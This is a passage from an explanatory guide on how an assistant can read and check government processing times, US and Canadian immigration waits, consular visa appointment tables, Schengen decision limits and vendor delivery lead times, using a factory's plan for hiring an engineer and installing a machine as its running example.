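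If the agency offers a data file or API, the assistant can get the figure there without running the page's script. An assistant that fetches the file itself may not be able to read its format. OpenAI's fetcher read JSON and PDF files but rejected CSV and XML, two common formats for tables, while Anthropic's and xAI's read all four. A developer can avoid the problem by writing a program that downloads the file and puts the relevant row into the prompt. The file should use the same statistic, category and office as the public tool, and its data should be at least as recent.

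Another option is a browser-operating agent, which controls a real browser, selects items from menus and reads the result on the screen. When the researchers opened their test pages in an automated browser, it displayed every code the scripts were meant to show. This suggests that such an agent could see the number of months on a page that a fetcher can't read. It could still select the wrong entry, so it should report the form, category and office it chose along with the figure.

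When the assistant needs only one number, asking the user to look it up is often quickest. ILSAA's *How to check processing times* (2024), a guide on a US government website, tells applicants to copy their case details from the notice they received after filing. The factory hasn't filed yet, so the assistant has to tell it what to select: "Please open the USCIS processing-time tool and select Form I-129, H-1B with the visa to be issued abroad, and Service Center Operations. How many months does it show, and what is the date of the data?" ILSAA suggests that people who aren't comfortable with the English-only tool ask their lawyer to check, and the factory could ask the lawyer preparing its petition.

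If none of this works, the assistant should tell the user that it couldn't read the official figure. It can offer Border Crossing Law's figure of 16 months, labeled as second-hand. If it doesn't have a second-hand figure either, it should leave the petition time blank in the factory's plan rather than fill it in from memory.

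## Reading a government processing-time page

An assistant that has found the official 16-month figure for the factory's petition still has to work out what it measures. It could be a typical wait, a slow one, a target or a forecast, and the factory would plan differently for each. USCIS and Canada's immigration department explain their methods on separate pages from the figures, so the assistant usually has to open a second page.

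### What USCIS counts

USCIS introduced its present display in May 2022. LexisNexis' *USCIS Changes Processing Times Website* (2022) reproduces the announcement, in which the agency defined a case's processing time as the number of months from receiving the form to issuing a decision. The published figure is the 80th percentile of processing times for cases the agency approved or denied over the previous six months. USCIS still appears to use the 80th percentile in 2026, since Border Crossing Law labels its November figures that way and NNU Immigration describes the same percentile for most forms. USCIS seems to update the figures about once a month, as Border Crossing Law has separate October and November data.

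USCIS counts processing time from when it receives the petition, so the factory has to add the weeks its lawyer needs to prepare it. The count includes denials as well as approvals, so the published time could fall if USCIS began to deny weak petitions sooner, even if approvals took as long as before.

The cases behind the figure are also older than "the previous six months" suggests. A petition that USCIS decided in mid-August 2026 after 16 months had arrived in April 2025. The engineer's petition will join the queue as it stands on the day the factory files it.

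The factory may not be entitled to ask USCIS what has happened as soon as the published time has passed. The American Immigration Lawyers Association raised this problem in a letter to the agency, *Recommendations to USCIS on Publicly Posted Processing Times for Benefits Requests* (2023). USCIS was accepting inquiries only about cases that had taken longer than 93% of completed ones. In the earlier example of ten applications, the published time, which is the 80th percentile, is 10 weeks, but the 93rd percentile is the slowest case, at 22 weeks. An applicant would have to wait 12 weeks past the published time before asking.

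USCIS said the higher threshold let its staff decide cases instead of answering inquiries. NNU Immigration's 2026 guide still puts the threshold above the published time. An assistant doesn't need to know the exact percentile, because applicants can enter their receipt date in a tool on the USCIS website to learn whether they can inquire yet. AILA reported that the tool and the online request form sometimes disagreed, and that some members got their requests accepted by phone after the form rejected them.

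The factory's form may not follow the 80% method. In 2023, AILA wrote that USCIS still appeared to use "cycle times" for several forms, including Form I-129. The American Immigration Council's 2018 fact sheet *How USCIS Estimates Application and Petition Processing Times* defines a cycle time as the number of pending cases divided by the number the agency completed in the latest month. It estimates how long the agency would need to finish all pending cases at that month's pace.

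If the 16 months is a cycle time, the factory can't assume 80% of petitions are finished by then. Border Crossing Law's label suggests USCIS may have moved the form to the newer method since 2023, but the firm could also have applied the general explanation to every form. Until the assistant checks the method for Form I-129 on the USCIS website, it should call the 16 months "the published time" and leave out the percentage.

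### Explanations of older methods

USCIS has changed its method several times, and guides to the earlier ones stay online.

| When | What USCIS posted |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Times based on the agency's goals |
| Just before 2017 | The goal, such as five months for a citizenship application, or, at an office that was falling behind, the date of the application it had most recently completed |
| 2017 | The date of the application most recently completed |
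| From March 2018, for four common forms | A range from the median to the 93rd percentile |
| From March 2018, for all other forms | A range with its upper end at about 130% of the estimated time |
| From May 2022 | A single figure, described as the 80th percentile |

The 2007 entry comes from the CIS Ombudsman (2007), a federal office that helps people who have problems with USCIS. The 2017 and 2018 entries come from the same office's bulletin, *USCIS Launches Pilot Program for Processing Times* (2018). The four common forms were the applications for citizenship, permanent residence and a replacement permanent resident card, and the petition to remove conditions on residence.

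Posting goals as if they were processing times misled many applicants. The CIS Ombudsman reported that real waits were often much longer than the posted ones, and that people became convinced that USCIS had lost their cases. The Ombudsman's caseload doubled in five years, and nearly 70% of those who asked the office for help in fiscal year 2017 reported delays.

LCR Capital's *Interpreting the USCIS processing times report* still describes the range from the median to the 93rd percentile. Case Predictor also gives the 50th and 93rd percentiles for citizenship applications, so it may have kept the 2018 method. An assistant that combined LCR's explanation with today's single figure could report that 93% of petitions finish within 16 months. The factory would then expect a one-in-14 chance of a longer wait, although the chance under the 80% method is one in five.

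An assistant can quickly check whether a guide is out of date by looking at how it presents the processing time. The USCIS tool has displayed a single time since 2022, so a guide that explains the lower and upper ends of a range describes an earlier version of the page.

### When two official figures disagree

USCIS also publishes medians for each fiscal year, and these can be far below the figures in its processing-time tool. In April 2024, the agency announced a median of 5.2 months for citizenship applications, the lowest since 2016, according to AILA's *USCIS Fact Sheet on Historical Processing Time Trends* (2024). Biz Legal Services' *USCIS Provides an Update on Processing Times* (2024) reports a median of 2.7 months for Form I-129.

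An assistant could therefore find both "2.7 months" and "16 months" for the factory's form, each with USCIS as its source. If the wait is 2.7 months, USCIS would decide the petition before the supplier delivered the machine, but if it is 16 months, the machine would arrive almost a year before the approval.

Both figures can be correct. The 2.7 months is a median for petitions decided in the first part of fiscal year 2024. It covers all categories of Form I-129 but excludes petitions whose employers paid for faster handling. The 16 months is a 2026 figure for one category, and probably an 80th percentile. AILA also noted in 2023 that the historical medians combined all USCIS offices, while the processing-time tool listed each office separately. AILA's example was the fiscal year 2023 median, which covered decisions from October 2022 to April 2023 on a page last updated in June.

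The assistant should use the current entry for the factory's plan and mention the median only as history, without averaging the two. If a current median for the same category existed, it would be worth giving next to the 80th percentile, so the factory could see from the gap how much the wait varies.

### What a single percentile leaves out

That gap was AILA's first complaint about the method. In summer 2023, the Nebraska Service Center published a time of 27.5 months for employment-based permanent residence. AILA pointed out that the published time would be the same whether most applicants had waited between 20 and 27 months or many had received a decision within 6 to 18.

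Until 2022, USCIS published a range of processing times, which gave applicants more information than the single number that replaced it. In July 2018, for example, the range for a family-based residence application at the Albuquerque field office was 10.5 to 23.5 months, so applicants could see that half of the cases took no more than 10.5 months. The American Immigration Council complained that such ranges were often quite broad. USCIS gave simplicity as one reason for the change and expected users to find it easier to estimate their wait.

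AILA disagreed, arguing that the 80th percentile is an unusually long wait and so can't give people a realistic estimate. It wanted USCIS to publish the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles instead. For the ten applications in the earlier example, those would be 4, 6 and 10 weeks, which would show an applicant that the middle half of cases took from 4 to 10 weeks.

The 80th percentile is more useful to the factory than AILA's argument implies, because the factory wants an installation date it is unlikely to miss. But the factory also needs to know how early the approval could come. If many petitions take six months, the engineer might be ready ten months before the planned date, and the factory might want the machine sooner. An assistant that has only the 80th percentile can't estimate how likely an early approval is, and it shouldn't invent a lower end for the range.

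AILA's second complaint concerns requests for evidence, in which USCIS asks an applicant for more documents. The processing time runs until USCIS decides, so it includes the wait for the applicant's reply. Suppose that 70 of 100 petitions get no request and take five months each, while the other 30 get one and take nine months. The 80th percentile is then nine months, although most petitions took five. AILA therefore also asked USCIS to publish the time until an officer first approves a petition, denies it or requests evidence.

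USCIS commonly gave applicants 84 days to answer a request for evidence, but under a new policy, some requests since August 5, 2026 have allowed only about 30, according to National Law Review's *USCIS’s New RFE Policy Is Already Having an Impact* (2026). A processing time based on the previous six months of decisions still includes many cases that had the longer deadline, so it is a poorer guide to new cases.

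An assistant shouldn't subtract the 54-day difference from the published time, because USCIS hasn't set a universal 30-day deadline and many applicants may have replied before the 84 days were up. It's more useful to suggest gathering documents before filing, because the engineer's records may have to come from abroad and need certified translations, and USCIS generally doesn't extend the deadline. Officers also now have more freedom to deny an incomplete petition without first asking for more evidence.

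The CIS Ombudsman returned to the subject in 2024 with a chapter called "Clarifying Processing Times to Improve Inquiries and Manage Expectations", listed in Erickson Immigration Group's *CIS Ombudsman Issues 2024 Annual Report* (2024). USCIS didn't respond to that year's recommendations in time for the report. The CIS Ombudsman's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) also left out the responses because the agency's new leadership wanted to revise the drafts.

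### How a growing queue makes the figure too low

AILA's third complaint was that USCIS calculates processing times from finished cases and ignores how many people are still waiting. Suppose an office has 6,000 cases pending. It receives 1,000 new ones each month and decides 1,000, always taking the oldest first. A new applicant's wait is:

wait = cases ahead ÷ cases decided per month = 6,000 ÷ 1,000 = 6 months

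On January 1, 3,000 extra applications arrive. The next applicant has 9,000 cases ahead and will wait nine months. But every case the office decides through the end of June arrived before the surge and took six months, so the published time stays at six months. The table shows the 80th percentile of processing times for cases decided in the previous six months, assuming the office updates its page on the first of each month without delay.

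| Date | Published time | Wait for someone who applies that day |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, before the surge | 6 months | 6 months |
| February 1 | 6 months | 9 months |
| August 1 | 6 months | 9 months |
| September 1 | 6.8 months | 9 months |
| October 1 | 7.8 months | 9 months |
| November 1 | 8.8 months | 9 months |
| December 1 | 9 months | 9 months |

The published time takes 11 months to catch up. Someone who applied just after the surge waits nine months and gets a decision around October 1, two months before the page first shows a nine-month wait. Any delay in publishing the data adds to the lag. An older USCIS explanation that LCR Capital reproduces gives a delay of about two months between capturing the data and updating the page. With that delay, the page in this example wouldn't reach nine months until February.

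Something similar happened in October 2020, when the cutoff dates in the State Department's monthly Visa Bulletin moved forward rapidly. These dates determine who can apply for employment-based permanent residence. USCIS received a record number of applications in October and November. According to AILA, the published times still reflected earlier decisions, so some applications appeared late within a few months of filing. Applicants sent inquiries about cases that weren't late, and answering them made extra work for USCIS.

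AILA asked for a method that accounts for the queue. The simplest version multiplies the number of cases ahead by the average time to complete a case. This works only if "time to complete" means the average time between one completed case and the next. An office that decides 1,000 cases a month completes one every thousandth of a month, so 6,000 cases would take six months. An assistant that instead multiplied 6,000 by a published processing time of six months would get 36,000 months.

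The cycle time that AILA criticized elsewhere in the same letter is almost the same calculation. In the example, it would have risen from six months to nine as soon as the extra applications arrived. But it depends on one month's output. If holidays cut that month's decisions from 1,000 to 500, the estimate for a queue of 6,000 is 12 months, and if overtime raises them to 1,500, it is four. An applicant with a complicated file also gets the same estimate as everyone else. AILA objected to presenting this estimate as a record of how long cases had taken.

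A queue can also grow without a surge in applications. GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Pending Caseload* (2021) reports that USCIS received about 8 to 10 million forms a year from fiscal year 2015 through 2019. Yet its pending caseload grew by an estimated 85% from fiscal year 2015 through 2020, and median processing times rose for six of the seven forms GAO examined. Officials blamed longer forms, more interviews, too few staff and the pandemic. A wait estimated from the number of pending forms and an old rate of decisions would have been too short.

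For a rough check on a published time, an assistant can look for the number of pending cases and the number decided per month. The American Immigration Council's *New Dashboard Reveals Insights Into USCIS Backlogs and Processing Trends* describes a collection of USCIS data on filings, processing times and backlogs for more than 190 types of application and petition, through fiscal year 2025. If a source gives no count of decisions, the assistant can work it out from the others:

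cases decided = pending at the start + cases filed − pending at the end

If the office starts a year with 6,000 pending cases, receives 15,000 more and ends with 9,000, it has decided 12,000, or 1,000 a month. At that rate, a new applicant would wait nine months. The assistant has to check that "backlog" in the source means every pending case, since some agencies count only cases that have passed a target time. It also needs data for the factory's category, not for Form I-129 as a whole.

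The formula assumes that the office takes cases in order. USCIS does this for employment-based residence cases at its field offices, according to an explanation quoted by Border Crossing Law, but elsewhere paid fast-track cases can move ahead. If 400 of the 1,000 monthly decisions went to such cases, only 600 would be left for the ordinary queue, and its 6,000 applicants would wait ten months instead of six.

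For these reasons, an assistant shouldn't replace the official figure with its own estimate. But if its rough estimate is much longer than the published time, it should tell the factory that the published time will probably rise.

### How clearing old cases makes the figure too high

The published time can also rise while new applicants' waits get shorter. Suppose the same office, without the surge, has set aside another 2,400 difficult files, all at least 30 months old. It hires staff, and for the next six months it decides 400 of these files and 1,200 ordinary cases each month. With 1,000 ordinary cases still arriving each month, the ordinary queue falls from 6,000 to 4,800. At 1,200 decisions a month, someone who applies at the end of this period waits four months, down from six.

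The processing-time page gives the opposite impression, because the published time jumps from six months to more than 30. A quarter of the decisions in the page's six-month window were on the old files. Ordinary cases made up the fastest 75%, so the 80th percentile, which sets the published time, falls among the old files. The median drops slightly, to 5.6 months.

According to AILA, the slowest cases include many that USCIS held up for background checks, investigations or other unusual reasons, and completing them raises the 93% inquiry threshold for everyone else.

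A user who sees the published time rise from 6 to 30 months may cancel a plan that would have worked. Before advising the user, an assistant should check whether the number of pending cases is rising or falling. If it is falling, the published time may have risen because the office is clearing old files. If it is rising, new applicants are more likely to face a longer wait too. News of a special effort to clear a backlog would also help explain the change. An assistant that finds neither the case numbers nor such news should say that it doesn't know why the published time rose.

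### Canada's two kinds of processing time

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) publishes both backward-looking and forward-looking processing times, and its processing-time tool indicates which kind each type of application has. According to IRCC's *How are processing times calculated?*, the backward-looking figures are the time it took to process 80% of complete applications in the past. IRCC bases the forward-looking figures on how many applications of that type are now waiting, how many it expects to process each month, and how many people Canada plans to admit that year.

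In the January surge above, a forward-looking figure would have risen to nine months right away, while a backward-looking one stayed at six until August. An assistant comparing two Canadian programs therefore needs to check that both figures are the same kind. A program with a forward-looking figure of nine months could be as fast as one with a backward-looking figure of six.

IRCC lists the three inputs but not the exact formula. A simplified version shows how they interact. Suppose 12,000 applicants are waiting for permanent residence and the department expects to process 1,000 a month. The annual plan also allows 12,000 admissions, or 1,000 a month, so the wait is 12 months. The next table changes one input at a time and calculates the wait from the lower monthly limit.

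| Change | Monthly limit | Estimated wait for 12,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 12 months |
| The government halves planned admissions to 6,000 a year | 500 | 24 months |
| The government raises planned admissions to 18,000 a year | 1,000, because staff can't process more | 12 months |
| Staff process 800 a month instead of the expected 1,000 | 800 | 15 months |

In the second row, the estimate doubles in a day even though nobody new has applied. A forward-looking figure can therefore be accurate when the department publishes it and become wrong when the government changes its targets. For a wait that runs into the next calendar year, an assistant should check whether the government has announced that year's admissions plan. It also shouldn't attach "80% of cases" to forward-looking figures, since IRCC gives that percentage only for backward-looking ones.

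A backward-looking processing time can be calculated only if there are enough recent decisions. For some applications, IRCC gives separate times by the country a person applies from, and it shows no time for countries with too few applications. A missing time doesn't mean that IRCC has stopped processing applications from that country. An assistant that finds no time for the applicant's country should say so, and if it gives a neighboring country's time instead, it should name that country.

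IRCC starts counting processing time only when it has a complete application with all fees paid. For an online application, that is when the applicant submits it, and for a paper one, it is the day the application reaches the department's mail room. An applicant who forgets a document or a fee may therefore overestimate how long the application has been in processing.

### Targets and paused clocks

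Some offices publish a target and the share of cases that met it. The Administrative Appeals Office, which reviews certain USCIS denials, aims to finish within 180 days of receiving a complete case record. Each quarter, it reports how many appeals it decided for each type of form and the percentage decided within 180 days (*AAO Processing Times April June 2025*).

If USCIS denied the factory's petition and the factory appealed, it would be reassuring to see that the office completed 95% of appeals for that form within 180 days. But the factory still wouldn't know how long the other 5% took, and the 180 days wouldn't include the time before the office had a complete record. An assistant that reported only "180 days" would be presenting the office's goal as its actual result.

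USCIS also offers premium processing, which lets employers pay an extra fee for faster action on some petitions. According to Financial Express' *H-1B, green card applicants may face longer waits* (2026), the time limit is 15, 30 or 45 business days, depending on the type of case. Until April 2024, USCIS counted calendar days. A 45-day limit counted in business days is at least nine weeks, rather than about six and a half.

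If the factory's petition qualifies for premium processing, the machine's 20-week delivery could again determine the installation date. Even with the longest limit, nine weeks for the petition plus the six-week interview wait from the first example is 15 weeks. The limit is for USCIS to act on the petition, so the assistant should check which actions count before treating it as an approval date. It should also check whether the limits have changed, since the government began reviewing a proposal to amend them on October 13, 2026, and hasn't published the details.

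With building permits, too, it can be unclear whether a published time is a target and which days it counts. Suppose the factory needs a permit for the machine's foundation, and the city's website gives "30 days" for plan review. City staff review the drawings for 20 days and send them back for corrections. The factory's architect takes 25 days to revise them, and the city takes another 10 days to approve the new version.

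| What the city counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the days when city staff have the drawings | 30 days |
| All days from submission to approval | 55 days |
| Only the first review | 20 days |

All three results describe the same permit. If the city pauses its clock while the architect works, it can report that it met its 30 days even though the factory waited 55 days. The 30 days might also be a target that the city often misses, or they might be business days, in which case the wait would be six weeks before any corrections.

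If an assistant can't find the city's definition, it should give the factory these questions to send to the permit office: "Is the 30 days a target or the time recent permits took? Does it include the days we spend on corrections? Are these calendar or business days?"

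## Reading a consular wait-time table

Once USCIS approves the petition, the engineer needs an interview at a US consulate. The State Department publishes interview waits in a table called Global Visa Wait Times, with one row for each embassy or consulate. To use the table, an assistant must know where the engineer will apply and for which visa, then choose between two kinds of wait, which can differ by months.

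### What each column measures

The table below explains the columns, using the figures for New Delhi on October 21, 2026, from Hindustan Times' *US visa wait times for Indians rise*.

| Column | What it measures | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas (B-1/B-2), average wait | Time from paying the fee to the interview, for people who had their interview in the previous month | 7 months |
| Visitor visas, next available appointment | Estimated wait for someone booking now | 11 months |
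| Student and exchange visas (F, M, J), next available appointment | The same estimate for these visas | 3 months |
| Work visas that need a petition (H, L, O, P, Q), next available appointment | The same estimate for these visas | 3.5 months |
| Crew and transit visas | The same estimate for these visas | 3 months |

A month in the table is always 30 days and a half-month is 15, including weekends and holidays, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *U.S. State Department Updates Global Visa Wait Times Website* (2025). A wait of 11 months is therefore 330 days.

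The department introduced the average on April 25, 2025, and kept the next available appointment alongside it, according to the immigration law firm BAL (2025). An assistant comparing today's wait with one from before that date should use the next-available column.

Only visitor visas have an average wait time. BAL's monthly summaries also call the work-visa figures "average wait times", although their column heading is "next available appointment". An assistant that copies the commentary would present the figure to the engineer as the time past applicants waited, when it is an estimate for new applicants.

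Some cells contain "NA" instead of a number. In August 2026, Chennai had an average visitor wait of 7 months but "NA" for all its next available appointments. BAL (2026) explains that this "NA" means the data isn't available, possibly because the consulate has paused appointments. It doesn't mean there is no wait. In the average column, "NA" often means only that the next appointment is within three months, because the department normally gives an average only where the next appointment is further away.

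The table doesn't cover people who qualify for an interview waiver. It also leaves out everything after the interview, which NDTV Profit's *US Visa Wait Times* (2026) lists as further checks (called administrative processing), the decision and the return of the passport. An older page, the American Institute in Taiwan's *Visa Wait Times*, separated the steps more clearly, giving the appointment wait in calendar days and the time to process an approved visa in working days. It excluded administrative processing and courier delivery from both. The factory's plan needs a separate allowance for those steps.

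### When the two visitor figures differ

New Delhi's October figures show an average wait of 7 months and a next available appointment 11 months away, and both can be right. People who were interviewed in September after a 7-month wait had paid the fee around February or March. BAL's reports for those months put the next available appointment 7 to 8 months away. The wait for new bookings grew after that, but that increase couldn't affect people who already had a date.

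Someone applying for a visitor visa on October 21 should have planned on an 11-month wait, until mid-September 2027. Using the average would have put the interview in mid-May, four months too early. The next available appointment is also the figure to use when the average is longer. In February 2026, Mexico City's average wait was 6.5 months, but its next available appointment was 2.5 months away. After booking, the applicant should replace the estimate with the confirmed appointment date.

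News reports often mix up the columns. In the November 24, 2026 update, Hyderabad had the longest next-available wait in India, at 10.5 months, according to Hindustan Times' *US visa appointments* (2026). NDTV Profit used the averages and put Mumbai first, at 9.5 months. Singh also called Mumbai's wait the longest in *US visa wait*, although the article listed Hyderabad at 10.5 months. An assistant that takes the headline from one report and the number from another could easily combine two different measures.

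### The engineer needs the work-visa column

Searches for "US visa wait time" tend to turn up waits for visitor visas, because far more people need those visas. They made up 83% of the temporary visa applications that consulates decided in fiscal year 2025, according to Mint's *US visa delays*. An assistant that gives the engineer the visitor figure could overstate or understate the wait, as these next-available waits from 2026 show.

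| Consulate | Visitor visa | Work visa | Error from using the visitor wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, November | 9 months | 2 months | 7 months too long |
| Hyderabad, November | 10.5 months | 6.5 months | 4 months too long |
| Beijing, August | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month too short |
| Shanghai, August | Under half a month | 3.5 months | At least 3 months too short |

The visitor wait is therefore not a safe upper limit. In Shanghai, the factory would have expected an interview within two weeks of approval and might have bought plane tickets.

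The work-visa column combines five classes of visa, so its figure may not apply to a particular class. Mwakilishi's *US Visa Delays Stretch Into 2027 as New Immigration Rules Take Effect* (2026) reported in May that Indian consulates had no H appointments until 2027. According to BAL, that month's table showed work-visa waits of 1 to 3 months at the four Indian consulates that had a figure. Both could be true if the open appointments were for other classes, such as L, or the article may have been describing an earlier situation. An assistant helping an H-1B engineer should mention the conflict and suggest asking the employer's lawyer what H appointments are available. The column heading doesn't include E or TN visas, so an engineer in either category needs to check the consulate's website.

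Worldwide figures don't help the engineer either. The State Department's *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026) puts the median wait for a temporary visa appointment at about 30 days. Hindustan Times' *US visa waits soar worldwide as consulates lose staff* cites a GAO average of 201 days for visitor interviews in fiscal year 2025, up from 26 in 2019. The figures differ partly because the first covers all temporary visas and the second only visitor visas, and partly because very long waits, such as Colombia's 597 days, raise an average more than a median.

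### How far the figures move between updates

Waits at a single consulate can change a lot within a few weeks. The next table shows Mumbai's waits in 2026, taken from BAL's monthly reports and, for October and November, from Hindustan Times. It has no row for January or September.

| Update | Visitor, average | Visitor, next available | Work, next available |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 13 | 9.5 months | 10 months | 1.5 months |
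| March 27 | 9 months | 9 months | 1 month |
| April 15 | 7 months | 7.5 months | 1 month |
| May 18 | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| June 18 | 9.5 months | 10 months | 1.5 months |
| July 21 | 11 months | 8.5 months | 1.5 months |
| August 17 | 14 months | 14 months | 1.5 months |
| October 21 | 12.5 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| November 24 | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | 2.5 months |

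The biggest jump came between BAL's July and August reports. A visitor who checked on July 21 would have expected an interview in early April 2027, but by 27 days later the expected date had moved to mid-October.

Mumbai's work-visa wait changed much less, but Kinshasa's more than tripled in a month to 12.5 months in June, according to BAL. Abu Dhabi's was already 14.5 months in BAL's April report.

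The averages can also rise faster than they would if consulates interviewed people strictly in the order they paid. In that case, nobody interviewed in July would have paid earlier than anyone interviewed in June, so the average could rise by at most one month per month. Mumbai's rose by three months between the July and August updates, and New Delhi's went from 2 months to 6.5 between January and February. One likely reason is that some people move to an earlier date, and newly opened appointments can go to people who have only just paid. A low average may therefore reflect a single month in which many recent applicants got early appointments.

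The department says it updates the table monthly, but from February to August 2026 the gap between updates ranged from 19 to 42 days. Even a fresh figure is only a placeholder for the factory, because the engineer won't book an appointment until the petition is approved, perhaps 16 months from now. The factory should check the table again then.

### Newly released appointments

Consulates regularly open more appointments, and people who already have a date can move to an earlier one. New Delhi's visitor waits show the effect:

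- October 21, 2026 + 11 months (330 days) = September 16, 2027
- November 24, 2026 + 9 months (270 days) = August 21, 2027

So someone who applied in November could expect an earlier interview than someone who had applied five weeks before. New bookings can only leave the first free date the same or push it later. It moved almost four weeks earlier, so the consulate must have added appointments or people must have cancelled. The October applicant could have tried to switch to one of the newly available appointments.

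The gain can be much larger. In Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, the next available visitor appointment was 14.5 months away in February 2026 and 4 months away in June. In June, an applicant who had booked an April 2027 appointment in February might have been able to move it to October 2026.

The factory still shouldn't build such a gain into its plan. The table doesn't show how many appointments are open, as Singh points out, and other applicants are looking for the same ones. BAL adds that applicants may be limited in how often they can reschedule. The next available date can also move many months later, as Mumbai's August figures show.

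It is safer for the engineer to book the first suitable appointment, plan on that date and keep checking for an earlier one. The engineer may not be able to see the calendar until they submit the visa application form and pay the fee, so an assistant usually can't check actual dates during early planning.

### Paying for an earlier interview

In June 2026, the State Department announced a $750 fee for a visitor-visa interview within ten business days, on top of the usual $185. It began offering these appointments in Mexico on July 21. On August 18, it added Canada and the embassies in Bogotá, Guatemala City, San José and Tegucigalpa.

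Some visitors can shorten their wait by paying for an expedited appointment. In August, the next regular visitor appointment in Bogotá was nine months away, so an applicant who found an expedited one could save more than eight months. According to the State Department's *Nonimmigrant Visa Expedited Appointment Pilot Program* (2026), applicants must first book a regular appointment. If an expedited one is available, they have ten minutes to pay for it, and they can't change the date or get a refund. Paying doesn't speed up the checks after the interview.

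The factory's engineer can't use the expedited appointment program, because it covers only B visas. Legit.ng's *US to End Expedited Visa Appointment Program in December 31 2026* (2026) reports that the department has confirmed the program will end on that date, and that only the same six locations are taking part. An assistant shouldn't suggest the program to someone who plans to book an interview in 2027 unless the department announces an extension.

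The closing date shows why an assistant should open the official page. The department's rule and its program page both give December 31, but BAL's August report gives December 1, and MIT's *DOS Announces Expedited Tourist Visa Appointment Pilot Program* (2026) gives December 21.

### Applying in another country

In the August table, the work-visa wait was 4.5 months in Hyderabad but under half a month in Manila and Seoul. An assistant might suggest that an engineer in India fly to Manila or Seoul for the interview. It could even cite an older State Department page, *Worldwide Visa Operations*, which encourages applicants to use any consulate with a shorter wait and promises not to disadvantage them.

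That advice is out of date. In September 2025, the department told applicants for temporary visas to book their interview in their country of nationality or residence. Applicants who rely on residence must be able to show that they live there. There are exceptions. For instance, people from countries where the United States has no routine visa service have to use a designated consulate elsewhere.

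The assistant should therefore ask for the engineer's nationality and country of residence before it compares consulates. An Indian engineer who lives in South Korea could use Seoul's figure, but one who lives in India should plan on an Indian consulate. Since the rule has changed before, the assistant should confirm it on the consulate's website. A wrong choice can also cost the engineer the visa fee, because applicants usually can't transfer it to another country.

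### Schengen visas have a limit for the decision

The rules for Europe's Schengen visa, which allows short stays in most EU countries and a few others, set a time limit for a different part of the process. Under Article 23 of the EU's Visa Code, a consulate must decide within 15 calendar days of receiving an admissible application. It can extend this to 45 days in individual cases, such as when an application needs closer examination.

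The limit doesn't include the wait for an appointment to hand in the application. Under Article 9, this appointment should "as a rule" take place within two weeks of the request, so the wait can be longer. The assistant has to look up the actual wait on the booking page of the consulate or the company that takes applications for it.

Suppose the factory wants the engineer to inspect the machine at the supplier's plant in Germany before it ships, and the first available appointment is 35 days away (an invented number).

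| Step | Normal limit | Extended limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the appointment | 35 days | 35 days |
| Decision | 15 days | 45 days |
| Total, without return of the passport | 50 days | 80 days |

An assistant that finds only the Visa Code would answer "15 days" and leave out more than two-thirds of the normal total. The US table is likely to lead to the opposite mistake, because it gives the wait for an appointment but not the time for a decision.

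## Reading a vendor's quote or published lead time

The third figure in the factory's plan is the machine's delivery time, which comes from a private company instead of an agency. An assistant that searches for it may find a supplier's quote to one buyer, a lead time on a product page or an average for a whole industry. Any of these could be "20 weeks", but the factory should rely only on a quote addressed to it when booking an installation crew.

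### Three kinds of vendor figure

A quote is a supplier's offer to one buyer for a particular machine, and its delivery terms can become part of the contract once the buyer accepts. Quotes are rarely online, because suppliers write them only on request, send them privately and base them on the chosen options and the current order book. If the factory has already ordered, the lead time is in its quote or order confirmation, so the assistant should ask for that document before searching.

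Public utilities and cities are an exception, since many of them post the bids they receive. A posted bid shows what a supplier offered another buyer on a certain day. The factory can compare its own quote with that bid but can't hold the supplier to the same terms.

A lead time on a product page normally describes a standard version of the product. The factory can use it to judge roughly how early to start asking, but the supplier hasn't checked it against this order.

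An industry average is even less specific. ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 55.5%* (2026), a monthly survey of purchasing managers at US manufacturers, reports that the average lead time for capital expenditures, which include machinery, was 175 days (25 weeks) in October 2026. The answers behind that average vary far too much for it to confirm the factory's 20 weeks, even though the two figures look close.

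| Lead time reported | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Hand-to-mouth (counted as 5 days) | 16% |
| 30 days | 5% |
| 60 days | 8% |
| 90 days | 14% |
| Six months | 28% |
| A year or more (counted as 360 days) | 29% |

ISM also measures how far ahead buyers commit to a purchase, so cautious buyers who order early can raise the average even if suppliers are as fast as before. By contrast, APQC's *Average supplier lead time in days on purchased materials* measures the time from when the buyer sends the order to when the goods arrive.

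### The parts of a quote

**Date and expiry.** Fayetteville PWC (2026), a North Carolina utility buying large transformers, asked bidders for prices that hold if it orders within 60 days of the bid date. If the factory waited 16 months for its petition before ordering the machine, a quote on those terms would expire long before the order. The new quote could have a different lead time as well as a different price. Fayetteville PWC (2025) had required shipment of the same type of transformer by August 1, 2027, and the 2026 tender moved the deadline to April 21, 2028.

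**Quantity.** Both tenders list the number of transformers as "Three (5)". A supplier may need longer to build five than three, so an assistant that finds a contradiction like this should ask which number is right.

A supplier may count its lead time from the order, the deposit or the buyer's approval of the drawings. Under America's Central Port's *Request for Proposals* (2024) for two transformers at an Illinois factory, the manufacturer can't start building until the buyer has approved its drawings. Bidders had to state separately how long they would take to submit the drawings and other documents, how long they would need after approval, and how long shipping would take. The buyer's review falls between the first two periods, so adding the three figures together would leave it out.

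Fayetteville's deadline is for shipping the transformers, although the price also covers delivery, unloading and placement on the foundation. A supplier could meet the deadline while the transformers are still in transit.

**Firm or estimated.** A quote with a firm price may still give only an estimated delivery date. The assistant should look for wording such as "estimated" or "approximately" next to the date, and for what the supplier owes the buyer if it delivers late. A company's purchasing system can also hold several dates for one order. *Enhancing Supply Chain Resilience* (2023), a paper on predicting when ordered goods will be available, treats the contract delivery time and the supplier's latest promised date as separate inputs.

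Suppose the factory's 20 weeks turns out to be "20 weeks from approval of drawings, ex works". Ex works means the supplier has done its part once the machine is ready for collection at the supplier's plant. Preparing and approving the drawings takes three weeks, and shipping takes four.

| Stage | Weeks | Weeks since the order |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier prepares the drawings and the factory approves them | 3 | 3 |
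| The supplier builds the machine | 20 | 23 |
| A carrier brings it to the factory | 4 | 27 |

If an assistant put 20 weeks into the plan, the installation crew would arrive seven weeks before the machine. If the factory sends the drawings back for changes, which adds two weeks, the wait grows to 29 weeks, and the supplier has still kept to its quote.

### How far quotes lie from an industry average

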